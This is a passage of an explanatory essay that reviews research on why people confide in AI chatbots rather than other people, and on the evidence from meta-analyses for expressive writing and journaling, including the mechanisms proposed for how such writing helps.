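Study 1 ended after participants made their choice. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a human, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in Study 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3. The human was another participant, who was given the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, the analysis covered 944 people who had talked about their experience.

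People who wanted the AI and got it were the most satisfied with their conversation. On a seven-point scale, they rated their satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who wanted the AI but got a human, and 1.30 points higher than people who wanted a human and got one. The results for enjoyment, empathy and the wish to continue were similar. People who wanted a human but got the AI generally rated it no higher than other participants rated their human partners. Only their satisfaction was higher, by about half a point, and that difference was clear only in the combined data from the two studies.

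Differences in the AI's messages don't seem to explain this. The researchers had a language model score the messages for empathy, and the scores were similar whether or not the recipient had chosen an AI. Apparently, people who wanted a reply from an AI were more pleased with the same sort of message than people who didn't.

A likely explanation is that people who chose the AI already thought well of it. It is less likely that people simply enjoy getting what they asked for, because those who talked to a human were no happier if they had chosen one. The researchers randomized the partner but not the choice, so their results can't show that choosing the AI made its support any better.

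#### What people chose next

After the conversation, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Because participants were randomly assigned, the conversation itself very probably caused most of this gap.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that talking to an AI makes people more willing to do so again, but the group sizes they report suggest that talking to a human changed more minds. Among people assigned to the AI, the share who wanted an AI rose by only about two points, from about 68%. Among those assigned to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These changes are approximate because the two questions were worded slightly differently, but the fall is much too large for the wording to explain.

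The most likely reason is that strangers were less judgmental than people had feared. After talking to one, participants rated humans 1.23 points better on not judging than they had beforehand. The AI's rating on this measure also rose, by 0.52 points, and its emotional support exceeded expectations by 1.07 points. The human partners' support did not exceed expectations, and people who had chosen a human received 0.69 points less support than they had expected. So five minutes with a mediocre listener corrected much of the fear of judgment, but someone who always confides in a chatbot would never learn that the fear was exaggerated.

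Participants gave all of these answers right after a single conversation. A fourth study by the same team followed people for a month and is relevant to whether chatbots replace other people.

### The human was a stranger

The main objection to these experiments is that hardly anyone with a personal problem has to choose between an AI and a stranger online. They can usually talk to a friend, partner or relative instead. The human listeners were also paid participants who knew nothing about the person except what they typed, and who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and report that in their fourth study, which did not specify a stranger, most people initially preferred to discuss personal issues with a human.

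Replacing the stranger with a friend could change the result in either direction. The woman would probably expect more comfort from a friend, who knows her sister, remembers the last quarrel and can put an arm round her. But she also cares more about his opinion and will see him again. Unlike the stranger, he could later hold what she said against her or grow tired of hearing about her family. The experiments therefore probably understate the social drawbacks of confiding in people one knows.

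Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, tested whether familiarity makes people more afraid of judgment. In one experiment, 1,099 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about how it felt and then all heard the same recorded message of support. The researchers told each person that the message came from a coworker, a hotline worker or an AI system. On a five-point scale, fear of negative judgment averaged 3.21 with the coworker, 3.12 with the hotline worker and 2.80 with the AI.

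The difference between the two humans could easily be due to chance, so the AI's advantage does not seem to depend on the human being a stranger. But an imaginary coworker is very different from a real sister, and the researchers ran this experiment in January 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

They later had 448 people describe a real unpleasant encounter and exchange one message each with either a human or a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. Fear of judgment was again lower with the chatbot (1.39 compared with 1.74), but both averages were close to the bottom of the scale. Anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the two groups. For everyday slights, people may be slightly more at ease with a chatbot than with a person, but feel no better afterwards.

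### How a practical question turns emotional

Access and the social drawbacks of confiding in someone can explain where people turn once they have decided to look for support. Shi and colleagues argue in their earlier essay, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, that many people never make that decision. They compare the process to becoming friends at work, where two people start by collaborating and one day share something personal.

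Suppose the woman asks ChatGPT to help her write an apology to her sister. A good draft requires some background, so she explains that her sister accused her of neglecting their mother, and adds that the accusation may be true. She has already disclosed something personal, even though she typed it as information for the draft.

Chatbots tend to open warmly, so the draft of the apology may arrive with a line like "It sounds as if this has been weighing on you." She responds to that line by writing that she hasn't slept properly for a week, the chatbot replies about her sleep, and within a few minutes the conversation is no longer about the apology.

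After another quarrel, she may remember that the conversation helped and open the chatbot for comfort. This time she is seeking support on purpose, so drift can explain how the habit starts but not why it continues. She may keep returning because the chatbot is always available, or because she would rather not tell anyone else.

She also drifts into confiding in the chatbot without having to decide that her trouble is worth someone's time, as she would before calling a friend. Each message is only a little more personal than the one before, so she never faces that decision.

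The evidence for drift is thinner than the evidence for the other explanations. Shi and colleagues rely partly on an analysis of Reddit's AI companionship community, many of whose members had not set out to find a companion. But these members are the people who drifted furthest. Someone who got help with an apology and then stopped using the chatbot would have had no reason to join.

Ajmani and colleagues, by contrast, describe turning to AI in a crisis as a deliberate choice and not something "passive or accidental". But they recruited people who remembered doing this and asked them why. Someone who had drifted into an emotional conversation about an email might not have thought the study was for her. Varadarajan and colleagues' list of reasons didn't include drift, although participants could write in a reason of their own, so that study could also easily miss it.

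Conversations with a chatbot about other things don't always drift into emotional support. Shi and colleagues assigned some people in a month-long study to discuss non-personal topics with ChatGPT, and software classed almost none of those conversations as emotional support. The drift probably requires a task that involves the user's own worries, such as writing an apology or a tense email to a manager, or preparing questions for a doctor.

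### Hard cases

One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what would have to change for someone to turn to a person instead of a chatbot. This works better than looking at what help is nominally available to them.

Someone with a therapist and several close friends may still type to a chatbot. If she does so only at night, when nobody is awake, and would call a friend about the same feelings at noon, the problem is lack of access at that hour. If she would still use the chatbot with a friend in the next room, the social downsides of confiding in someone are a better explanation. If she was already using it to prepare for a difficult meeting, she may never have considered talking to a friend. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants could report being in therapy and wanting to spare other people, but the survey did not follow individual episodes in this way.

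Sometimes the person someone would normally confide in is the cause of the distress. Conflict or loss in a relationship set off about 40% of the crises in Ajmani and colleagues' study. One respondent had no support apart from her boyfriend, and she was having problems with him. She had lost access to her usual listener, though not because of a waiting list or price. Confiding in someone else instead can have social consequences. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister could tell their brother, but he might take sides or repeat it to other relatives.

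Some teenagers use chatbots for emotional support even though they already have other help. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary-school pupils in England. Only 2.7% had used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of them were also getting help from friends, family or professional services. Around two-thirds still wanted more support. They may have had some help but not enough, and asking whether they had anyone to turn to would not reveal this. Wanting more support does not show why they also used a chatbot, because the help they wanted might have been another hour with a counsellor.

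In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 27.7% thought their concern wasn't serious enough for professional help, which none of the three explanations quite fits. Some may not have wanted to burden a busy therapist, which would be a kind of social reason for not seeking help. Others were probably right that an argument or a bad week doesn't need treatment. They may just have wanted to talk about it, and people can start a conversation with a chatbot however mild their distress.

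### Which reasons also apply to a notebook

Almost everything that makes a chatbot easier to confide in than a person is also true of a notebook. A notebook costs little and is available at one in the morning. As long as nobody else reads it, writing in it won't worry anyone, leave the writer owing a friend a favor, or lead a clinician to hospitalize them. These reasons explain why people avoid telling another person, but not why they choose a chatbot over paper.

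Either a chatbot or a journal can be more private, depending on who the user wants to keep from reading it. The chatbot's maker receives what the user types, but a sister is more likely to open a notebook in a drawer than to get into a chatbot account.

Wanting a reply is a reason to use a chatbot rather than a journal. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, expected emotional support was the strongest predictor of choice, and the people who chose AI thought it could provide nearly as much support as a stranger could. Writing in a notebook can help someone put a feeling into words, but she won't get a reply saying that the feeling makes sense or suggesting how to begin a difficult phone call. A notebook also does less for the 40.1% in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who had no one they trusted to talk to, if they wanted a reply.

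People are also much less likely to drift from a practical task into writing about their feelings when they use a notebook. Someone might start a shopping list and end up writing about her mother, but she wouldn't ask a notebook to draft an apology, and it wouldn't reply with sympathy that encouraged her to go on. She usually has to decide to write about her feelings and keep going without prompting.

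Neither Varadarajan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues asked participants why they hadn't written their feelings down instead. Both studies compared AI only with other people, so they can't show how many users would have been content with a notebook. If the woman only wants to let her friend sleep, a notebook would serve just as well, but if she has one beside the bed and still reaches for her phone, she probably wants a reply.

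## How much writing about feelings helps

A notebook can't reply, so any benefit from journaling has to come from the writing itself. Researchers have tested the effects of writing in randomized experiments, most of them using some version of the expressive-writing protocol. On average, writing helps a little, but much less than the first studies suggested, and it may do nothing lasting for depression.

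In most of these experiments, people write for about 20 minutes on three consecutive days. The standard instructions, quoted in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018), are to "really let go and explore your deepest emotions and thoughts" about an important emotional issue. Participants can change topic from day to day, and are asked to ignore spelling and keep writing until the time is up. The control group usually describes something dull, such as the room they are in.

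### The first experiment

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, Pennebaker and Beall (1986) randomly assigned 46 psychology students to four groups and had them write alone for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. The first group described trivial things, such as their shoes or a tree. The second wrote about their feelings over an upsetting experience without saying what had happened, the third described what had happened without mentioning their feelings, and the fourth wrote about both.

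Many of the essays were about deaths, break-ups and family fights. One woman wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he had drowned on his first outing alone. The students marked their essays only with a number and put them in a box, and nobody commented on them.

The researchers measured mood before and after each session by adding up 1-to-7 ratings of feelings such as sadness, guilt and anxiety. They also obtained records of visits to the student health centre. The visit counts below are each group's total for illness, calculated from the published averages.

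| What the group wrote about | Students | Average change in negative mood | Visits in the 11 weeks before | Visits in the 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial topics | 12 | −1.0 | 4 | 16 |
| Feelings only | 12 | +1.7 | 4 | 19 |
| Facts only | 11 | +0.6 | 3 | 16 |
| Facts and feelings | 11 | +3.8 | 6 | 6 |

Students who wrote about both facts and feelings felt worst straight after writing, but they were the only group whose health centre visits didn't go up. Some increase was to be expected, because the period after the writing was longer than the one before it and included the winter.

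This result made the protocol famous, but it depends on about ten visits to a doctor. If the writing had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in eighteen. Pennebaker and Beall called their results "promising rather than definitive". They had told the students after the last session that writing might be good for their health, which could have made some of them slower to see a doctor. Some students had also started writing about their worries on their own, so any benefit may have come partly from this new habit.

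The experiment also provides little evidence about emotional recovery. Its main result concerned illness, and only one of the 46 students went to the counselling centre for psychological reasons all year.

### How the estimate shrank

The meta-analysis *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998) combined 13 randomized experiments with 806 healthy people and found an average effect of d = 0.47, close to what psychologists call medium. Writing improved psychological well-being (0.66), reported physical health (0.42) and outcomes such as grades and finding a job (0.33). It had almost no effect on habits such as drinking and exercise (0.03). Pennebaker was an author of eight of the 13 studies, but the other five had slightly better results, so the effect didn't depend on his involvement.

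Eight years later, Frattaroli's *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (2006) combined 146 randomized studies with almost 11,000 participants. It excluded studies in which experimenters gave feedback on what people had disclosed. The average effect was r = .075, where r is the correlation between being in the writing group and doing better (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is equivalent to a d of about 0.15, a third of Smyth's figure. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about .05 to .10, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the effect.

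Reinhold and colleagues looked only at depressive symptoms, in 39 trials with 4,009 adults not selected for physical illness or trauma. Soon after the last session, the writers' symptoms had improved slightly more than the control group's (0.09). At the first follow-up, about six months later on average, the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. That small advantage disappeared when they excluded one trial with an implausibly large effect.

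A newer meta-analysis, *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (2023), is more favourable. It combined 31 trials with a total of 4,012 people who were healthy or had only mild symptoms, and found a delayed benefit with an effect size of 0.12.

The table gives all four results with benefits as positive numbers. The last two results are Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen writer would do better than a randomly chosen control.

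| Meta-analysis | Studies | Outcome | Effect | Writer does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | Health, well-being and functioning | 0.47 | 63% |
| Frattaroli | 146 | Health, well-being and functioning | 0.15 | 54% |
| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Depressive symptoms at first follow-up | 0.03 | 51% |
| *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing* | 31 | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 | 53% |

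The last two disagree about timing, with one finding a benefit that faded and the other a benefit that took time to appear. Only about a third of the trials in Reinhold and colleagues' analysis measured symptoms straight after the writing, so their early and late averages come from different sets of trials. Frattaroli also found larger effects in studies with less than a month of follow-up. It is unclear when the benefit arrives, but the two estimates of its size are compatible, since a lasting effect of about 0.1 falls within both confidence intervals.

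#### Why the early figure was too high

Frattaroli suggests that her average was lower than Smyth's because 48% of her studies were unpublished, compared with 23% of his, and unpublished studies tend to find smaller effects. This difference can explain only a little of the gap. In her data, the average r was .095 for published studies and .054 for unpublished ones. With Smyth's mix of the two, her average would have been about .086, still far below his .23.

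The kind of participant doesn't explain much either. Smyth's participants were all healthy, while Frattaroli's included patients. But Frattaroli found no clear difference in the overall effect between studies of sick people and other studies, or between students and non-students.

Chance and selective publication probably inflated the early results. A typical experiment had about 60 participants, so its estimate of d could easily be wrong by half a standard deviation in either direction. If the true effect is 0.15, some studies will find 0.6 and others will find that writing does harm. Researchers who got 0.6 had more reason to publish and to run another study. About 28 missing studies of average size with no effect would reduce Smyth's estimate from 0.47 to 0.15, although he calculated that it would take 199 to make his result statistically non-significant. The few unpublished studies he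 found had effects just as large as the published ones, which counts against this explanation.

#### Recent reviews

More recent reviews cover particular groups and variations on the task. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* reports that the most consistent benefits were for stress, depressive symptoms and trauma-related distress, though not every study found them. In *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*, Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 studies of writing about positive things, such as gratitude or one's best possible future. They found fairly consistent benefits for well-being, but rated the quality of every study as poor or fair. Neither review gives much reason to return to Smyth's figure.

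### What an effect of 0.15 means

For two groups of equal size, the conversion from r to d is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.15 / √(1 − 0.0056) ≈ 0.15

If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen writer does better than a randomly chosen control is

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.106) ≈ 0.54

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two people varies more than one person's score does. So the writer would do better 54% of the time.

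Frattaroli's figure also happens to round to 54%, but it measures something different. She calculates that if half of all participants in a study improved, 54% of writers would improve, compared with 46% of controls.

An effect of 0.15 would be about three-quarters of a point on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, assuming a standard deviation of 5. Few people would notice a change that small in themselves.

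Frattaroli argues that the small benefit of writing about feelings is still worth having, because writing is free and takes about an hour in total. She compares it with taking aspirin after a heart attack, which doctors consider valuable even though its effect is smaller (r = .034). But the aspirin figure is about deaths, and saving a few lives in a hundred is important, whereas a slight average improvement in mood may not be. Her argument that writing is free and quick is better, at least for somebody choosing between writing and doing nothing. It doesn't apply to someone who writes instead of getting treatment she needs, since the average effect of psychotherapy that Frattaroli cites is r = .322, about four times that of writing.

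#### What the average can hide

A small average effect could mean that nearly everyone benefits slightly, or that a few people benefit a lot. If one writer in five improved by 0.75 standard deviations and the rest not at all, the average would be 0.15. It would also be 0.15 if three in ten improved by that much and one in ten got worse by the same amount. There are some signs that the effect varies between people. When Pennebaker ranked his participants by how much they had improved, the bottom third did no better than controls, and a few studies of people with severe problems found harm.

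Such a mixture would be hard to detect. In the first example, writers' scores would be only about 4% more spread out than controls'. Reinhold and colleagues suggest that the wide spread of scores in their trials may mean that some people benefit and many don't, but the spread alone is weak evidence because people's depression scores vary widely whether or not they write.

Most writers can't be getting a large benefit if the average improvement is 0.15 standard deviations. If 80% improved by half a standard deviation, the other 20% would have to get worse by 1.25 standard deviations each to produce that average, and researchers would have noticed harm on that scale.

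### When writing helps more

Frattaroli compared studies that had run the experiment in different ways. The table shows average values of r.

| Comparison | Outcome | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three sessions, or fewer | Overall | .082 | .040 |
| Sessions of at least 15 minutes, or shorter | Overall | .080 | −.007 |
| Writing alone, or in a room with other participants | Overall | .085 | .034 |
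| Specific questions or examples, or neither | Psychological health | .094 | .011 |
| Instructions to choose an undisclosed topic, or none | Psychological health | .092 | .042 |
| Writing at home, or in a controlled setting | Psychological health | .122 | .034 |
| Keeping the writing, or handing it in | Psychological health | .178 | .050 |

The differences for number of sessions, undisclosed topics and keeping the writing could fairly easily be due to chance. Effects were also larger when the event was more recent, but writing by hand, typing and talking showed no clear difference. If the woman prefers typing, she has no reason to expect less benefit because of it.

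Reinhold and colleagues' results for depression support two of these findings. Each extra session increased the benefit by about 0.03, and a specific topic, such as a divorce, increased it by about 0.1. Both results are consistent with the idea that writing helps people work through one particular problem.

Other findings conflict. Smyth found larger effects in studies that spread the writing over a longer period, Frattaroli found no difference, and the 2023 meta-analysis found that sessions one to three days apart worked best. Smyth also found larger effects in studies with more men, while Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects in studies with more women.

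People in more distress have more room to improve, but the evidence is mixed on whether they benefit more from writing. In the eight studies that Frattaroli could check, people under more stress benefited somewhat more, mainly in their physical health. But Reinhold and colleagues found no larger effect on depression in trials whose participants were more depressed at the start. In about 40% of their comparisons that reported a starting score, the writers' average was already above the cut-off for mild depression, so low starting scores can't easily explain the disappointing result.

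All these comparisons are limited because the studies weren't randomly assigned to be long or short, or private or public. Frattaroli also ran more than 100 such tests, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty would look significant by chance. In eight studies that met most of the best conditions, she found an average r of .200, or a d of about 0.4. She calls this preliminary evidence, and it probably overstates what good instructions can achieve, because she used the same collection of studies to identify those conditions.

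### Feeling worse straight after writing

Expressive writing tends to worsen people's mood at first, as Pennebaker and Beall saw, and this is one of the most consistent findings in this research. Smyth put the average increase in distress from before to after writing at d = 0.84. At that size, a randomly chosen writer would be more upset than a randomly chosen control about 72% of the time.

Researchers generally assume that the distress people feel after writing fades within an hour or two, but it may sometimes last longer. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* describes a study of people with rheumatoid arthritis who wrote at home and were still in a worse mood a week later. Reinhold and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly fewer depressive symptoms soon after the last session. Both results can be right, because someone can leave a session upset and still have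 had a better week overall.

Feeling worse doesn't seem to mean the writing is working. In Smyth's analysis, studies where writing caused more distress didn't find more benefit later. Pennebaker and Beall likewise found no consistent relation between how students reacted to the writing and how their health changed.

Someone who writes only once may feel worse afterward without improving later. In Frattaroli's analysis, the average effect on psychological health was r = .007 in studies with fewer than three sessions and .063 in those with three or more.

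### From the protocol to an ordinary diary

Unlike participants in an experiment, people who keep a diary choose when and what to write. They may skip the nights when they most need to think something through, or they may keep writing for years.

Frattaroli found larger effects on psychological health when people wrote at home and kept what they had written, as diarists usually do. However, the home studies tended to have more sessions and were more likely to tell the writers, but not the control group, to expect a benefit. Studies with such unequal expectations had an average r of .240 for psychological health, compared with .045 for the others. Much of the apparent advantage of writing at home could come from participants' hope of benefiting, or from their telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

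Diarists' own reports probably exaggerate the benefit too. In Frattaroli's data, the effect on how positively people regarded the exercise was r = .270, almost five times the effect on their psychological health (.056). Zech and Rimé found a similar pattern with talking: people considered it helpful even though the memory upset them as much as before. One of Pennebaker and Beall's students reported months later that she now wrote whenever she was worried and felt better afterwards. Her relief may have been real, but we can't tell from her report whether she would have felt better without writing.

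Trials of journaling have had more favorable results than the large meta-analyses. Moreno (2025), in *Low-Cost Therapy*, reports on a review of 20 randomized trials in which 68% of journaling interventions produced statistically significant improvements in mental-health symptoms. That is far more than chance would produce, but the percentage doesn't measure how large the improvements were. It will also be too high if trials that worked were more likely to be published. The trials differed widely, and many had flaws in their methods.

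Even in a good trial of journaling, researchers have to assign journals to people who hadn't decided to keep one, so that the comparison is fair. People who start a diary on their own may be better suited to it and benefit more, or they may just like it more, as people who chose an AI listener did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The woman with the notebook can reasonably expect a small benefit, but that estimate comes from studies of people who wrote for a few days on a researcher's instructions.

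## How writing about feelings works

Psychologists still disagree about why writing about an upsetting experience helps. Frattaroli quotes the psychologist Laura King, who concluded in 2002 that expressive writing benefits health and that "no one really knows why".

Researchers have proposed that writing about feelings helps because it ends the strain of holding something back, dulls distress through repetition, names a feeling, turns jumbled memories into an ordered account, lets people see themselves from a distance, or gives them a sense of control. A single session could do several of these at once, so comparing it with writing a description of a room can't show which of them helped. Better tests change one part of the writing task and keep the rest the same.

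### Release from holding back

The oldest explanation comes from Freud's idea of catharsis. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister has never told anyone that she avoids visiting their mother. Keeping this secret takes effort, and over time the stress of that effort harms her health. Once she writes the secret down, she can stop making the effort. It isn't obvious why private writing should have this effect, since she still has to hide the secret from her family.

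If writing helped mainly through release, people should benefit most from writing about things they had never told anyone. In 1992 Greenberg and Stone randomly assigned people to write about a trauma they had already discussed or one they had kept to themselves. According to Frattaroli, which kind they wrote about made no difference. Two later experiments by another team contradicted each other.

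In 1996, Greenberg, Wortman and Stone gave some people a brief description of a trauma that had never happened to them and asked them to write about it as if it had. These people, and others who wrote about a real trauma, then made fewer visits to the doctor for illness than a control group. The people who wrote about an imaginary trauma could not have been hiding their feelings about it for years, although an imaginary bereavement might stir up feelings about a real one.

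The theory also implies that people who habitually hide their feelings should gain the most. *How benefits of expressive writing vary as a function of writing instructions* (2010), an experiment with 130 students, supports this. Asian students, whom the researchers had expected to be more reserved, and students with strongly mixed feelings about showing emotion benefited most. But in an earlier study, people who were less inclined to hold back benefited more, and Frattaroli found no clear advantage for inhibited people across studies. She also found that writing about recent events had larger effects, even though people have had less time to hold back their feelings about them, and that writing didn't clearly reduce stress. Releasing hidden feelings may matter to someone with a real secret, but it can't explain most of the benefit.

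### Repeated exposure

Therapists treat phobias and post-traumatic stress by having people repeatedly face what they fear until it frightens them less. Writing might work the same way. The woman has been pushing the quarrel out of her mind because it hurts. When she writes about it for twenty minutes, she has to stay with the memory, and nothing terrible happens. It hurts a little less the next evening, and eventually she can hear her sister's voice on the phone without flinching.

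This would explain why people often feel worse straight after writing, and why a single short session does little good. It also predicts that unwanted memories of the event will become less frequent or less painful. The review *Leisure Activities* describes an experiment by Klein and Boals in which students wrote about a bad experience, a good one or something neutral. Those who wrote about a bad experience had fewer intrusive thoughts afterwards and larger gains in working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

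Other trials found no drop in intrusive thoughts. Frattaroli mentions the possibility that the thoughts come as often as before but no longer make people depressed, which would still be a kind of dulling. The results for imaginary trauma are harder to explain, because the people who wrote about it had no painful memory of the event to get used to.

### Naming the feeling

Naming an emotion, which psychologists call affect labelling, might calm people even if they learn nothing new. The proposed explanation is that finding the word activates a region at the front of the brain, which then reduces activity in the amygdala, a brain structure that responds to threats.

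*Putting Feelings Into Words* (Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2007) tested this by scanning the brain activity of 30 adults as they looked at photographs of faces, most of them frightened or angry. In one task, participants chose which of two words, such as "scared" and "angry", matched the expression. In another, they chose which of two first names matched the person's sex. Both tasks involved looking at an emotional face and picking a word, but only the first involved naming an emotion.

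The amygdala was less active when people named the emotion than when they chose a first name. If naming the emotion made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. Choosing a first name was quicker, but the result held when the researchers accounted for the difference in speed. The published figures imply that only about two-thirds of people would show the drop, if the differences between people followed a bell curve.

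The right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was the only region more active during emotion naming. People with a larger increase there tended to have a larger drop in amygdala activity (r = −0.51). This is a correlation across 30 people, so it doesn't establish that the first change caused the second. The researchers' further analysis, which placed a third brain region between the two, also rests on correlations.

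Choosing a word for a stranger's face is also very different from keeping a diary. The woman has to find a word for her own feeling, without two options to choose from. The experiment measured brain activity and did not show that anyone felt better, either at the time or a month later.

Writing experiments suggest that naming feelings isn't enough to produce a lasting benefit. In Pennebaker and Beall's experiment, students who wrote only about their feelings did no better than those who described trivial things. Lieberman said in a UCLA article that talking or writing may help a sad or angry person apart from any insight they gain, but that the effects are probably modest.

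### Building an ordered account

After the quarrel, the woman may remember her sister's face, one sentence and a jolt of shame, without much to connect them. To write about the quarrel, she has to put these memories in order, and if she writes "because", she has to give a reason. As she does this, the quarrel may become an event she can explain, and she may have less need to keep thinking about it. Explaining it may also involve reappraisal, which means changing how she feels about the quarrel by interpreting it differently.

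Pennebaker and colleagues asked people who had found writing helpful why it had helped. Most described gaining insight, and few described letting something go. Pennebaker then pooled the essays from his first five experiments and used a computer program to count causal words, such as "because" and "effect", and insight words, such as "know" and "consider". The people who benefited most used more of these words as the writing went on, while those who didn't benefit showed no increase.

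That finding is a correlation. Pennebaker didn't assign anyone to use more causal words, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened. The same objection applies to a study of 52 adolescents, cited in the review *Research Progress on Influencing Factors and Intervention Measures of Post-traumatic Growth*, that linked these words to a sense of having grown through a trauma.

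Experiments in which researchers tell people to look for insight are more informative. Frattaroli found three that compared such instructions with the usual ones. The instructions made no difference in two studies with fewer than 50 participants each, but helped in a third with more than 120, all of whom had rheumatoid arthritis. In the 2010 experiment, researchers randomly assigned 130 students to express their emotions about an event, reappraise it, do both or write something neutral. Over four months, reappraisal reduced physical symptoms and emotional expression protected against a decline in positive mood, but doing both worked best. This fits Pennebaker and Beall's finding that only students who wrote about both facts and feelings seemed to benefit.

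Frattaroli's wider comparison gives the theory less support. Studies that instructed people to seek insight did not have larger effects, though there were only six of them, against 110 with standard instructions. Leaving a week between sessions was no better than writing on consecutive days, even though it gave people more time to think. The theory also does not easily explain the imaginary trauma result, because those participants had no experience of their own to make sense of.

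### Seeing oneself from a distance

Self-distancing means looking back on an experience as an observer would. The woman might picture herself and her sister from the kitchen doorway, as two tired people arguing. She may then be less caught up in her anger and more able to understand why her sister shouted. This distance would help her build an account of the argument, and both the distance and the account would make the memory less upsetting.

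*Stepping Back to Move Forward* (Park, Ayduk and Kross, 2016) reports two experiments that tested this idea. Participants first thought about a distressing experience. In the first experiment, they then wrote for 15 minutes on three consecutive days about either that experience or something unemotional. The second experiment added a group who only thought about the experience.

A day after the last session, the people who had written about their distress took a more distant view of it than the others did. People with a more distant view also tended to have weaker emotional reactions a month later in both experiments, and six months later in the second. The writing probably caused the distance, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote about their distress, but the link between distance and later reactions is a correlation, since they didn't randomly assign distance. People also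 gained more distance if they came to use more causal words, fewer negative emotion words, and "I" and "me" less often, but this is a correlation too.

If distance itself helps, telling people to write from a distance should make writing more helpful. Giovanetti, Revord and colleagues (*Self-Distancing May Be Harmful*, 2019) expected this, at least for people prone to depression. They asked students to write about their most stressful event for five to ten minutes a day for two weeks. Some wrote normally, while others referred to themselves by name and as "he" or "she", as if they were characters in a novel.

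Students who wrote in the third person had more symptoms of depression afterward than those who did ordinary expressive writing. On a scale from 0 to 63, they averaged 7.97 in the first experiment, compared with 4.77 for the ordinary writing group. In the second experiment, which had 80 students, the averages were 9.23 for third-person writing, 4.81 for ordinary writing and 6.57 for students who only listed the day's most stressful event. Third-person writing in the second experiment mainly harmed students who tended to interpret bad events very negatively.

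This doesn't rule out a benefit from distance that develops naturally. The instructions also asked students what the event meant about them and their future, and a harsh judgment may sound more factual in the third person. A single exercise may also affect people differently from two weeks of daily writing. *Can self-distancing benefit adjustment to bereavement* reports that bereaved people felt fewer negative emotions after recalling their loss once from an observer's perspective. But the students' results are a good reason not to keep a whole diary in the third person.

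### A sense of control

Writing may also make people more confident that they can handle their emotions. The woman sits down expecting to be overwhelmed, describes the quarrel, and finds that she can stop after twenty minutes and make tea. The next time the memory comes back, she is less afraid of it. In King's version of the theory, a painful event makes it harder for people to tell from their feelings whether their lives are going the way they want, and writing helps them work out their goals and how to reach them.

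Either version could explain why people don't always have to write about something painful. Cameron and Nicholls had students describe problems they had met at college and think of ways to solve them. These students' health improved as much as that of students who did ordinary expressive writing. King found that people who described a future in which everything had gone well cut their visits to the doctor by at least as much as people who wrote about a trauma. The imaginary trauma result also fits this view, since people can practise handling strong feelings about somebody else's misfortune.

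Frattaroli found no clear improvement in direct measures of self-regulation, the ability to manage one's own emotions and behaviour, so the theory's middle step lacks evidence. Symptoms of depression did improve in her analysis, as the theory predicts, but the later analysis by Reinhold and colleagues found no lasting benefit for those symptoms.

### Weighing the explanations

Frattaroli checked the predictions of several theories against her 146 studies and concluded that exposure had the most support and release from holding back had very little. All four of exposure's predictions held, but two barely did. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell marginally, and studies of people with a history of trauma had larger effects only on how participants regarded the exercise. The other two predictions were that more sessions and longer sessions would work better, but almost any of the theories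 would predict that, because someone who writes for longer also has more time to build an account or practise handling a feeling.

She also considered whether writing works by changing how people treat each other. *How Do I Love Thee* (2006) suggests that people who reflect on their emotions on paper may then express them more openly in conversation. Across 16 studies, writers' relationships improved slightly (r = .060), but two unpublished studies with no effect would make that result non-significant. If the idea is right, the notebook may help the woman mainly by making her more likely to phone her sister.

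Frattaroli's comparison didn't cover naming feelings or self-distancing. Based on the experiments so far, the most likely explanation for a lasting benefit is that people both face the memory for long enough and reach a new understanding of it. That conclusion relies heavily on small studies of students, and it still doesn't easily account for the imaginary-trauma results.

### Three entries about one quarrel

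Suppose the woman writes about the quarrel on three consecutive nights. The table shows some of her sentences and the mechanisms each could engage.

| Night | Sentence | What it could engage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "She had no right to speak to me like that." | None of the six, though it may bring relief |
| Monday | "I've never told anyone that I let her calls ring out." | Release from holding back |
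| Monday | "I can still see her by the sink, saying I leave Mum to everyone else." | Exposure |
| Monday | "She said it because she's selfish, and she always has been." | None, despite the "because" |
| Tuesday | "I'm angry, but mostly I'm ashamed." | Naming the feeling |
| Tuesday | "My stomach still drops when I picture the sink, but less than last night." | Exposure |
| Tuesday | "I'm scared too, because Mum asked me the same question three times on Sunday." | Naming the feeling; the start of an account |
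| Wednesday | "She shouted because she'd taken Mum to hospital twice that week and I never asked how it went." | An ordered account |
| Wednesday | "If two friends of mine had this fight, I'd think they were both worn out." | Distance |
| Wednesday | "I can't do weekdays, but I can take Sundays, and I'll tell her tomorrow." | A sense of control |

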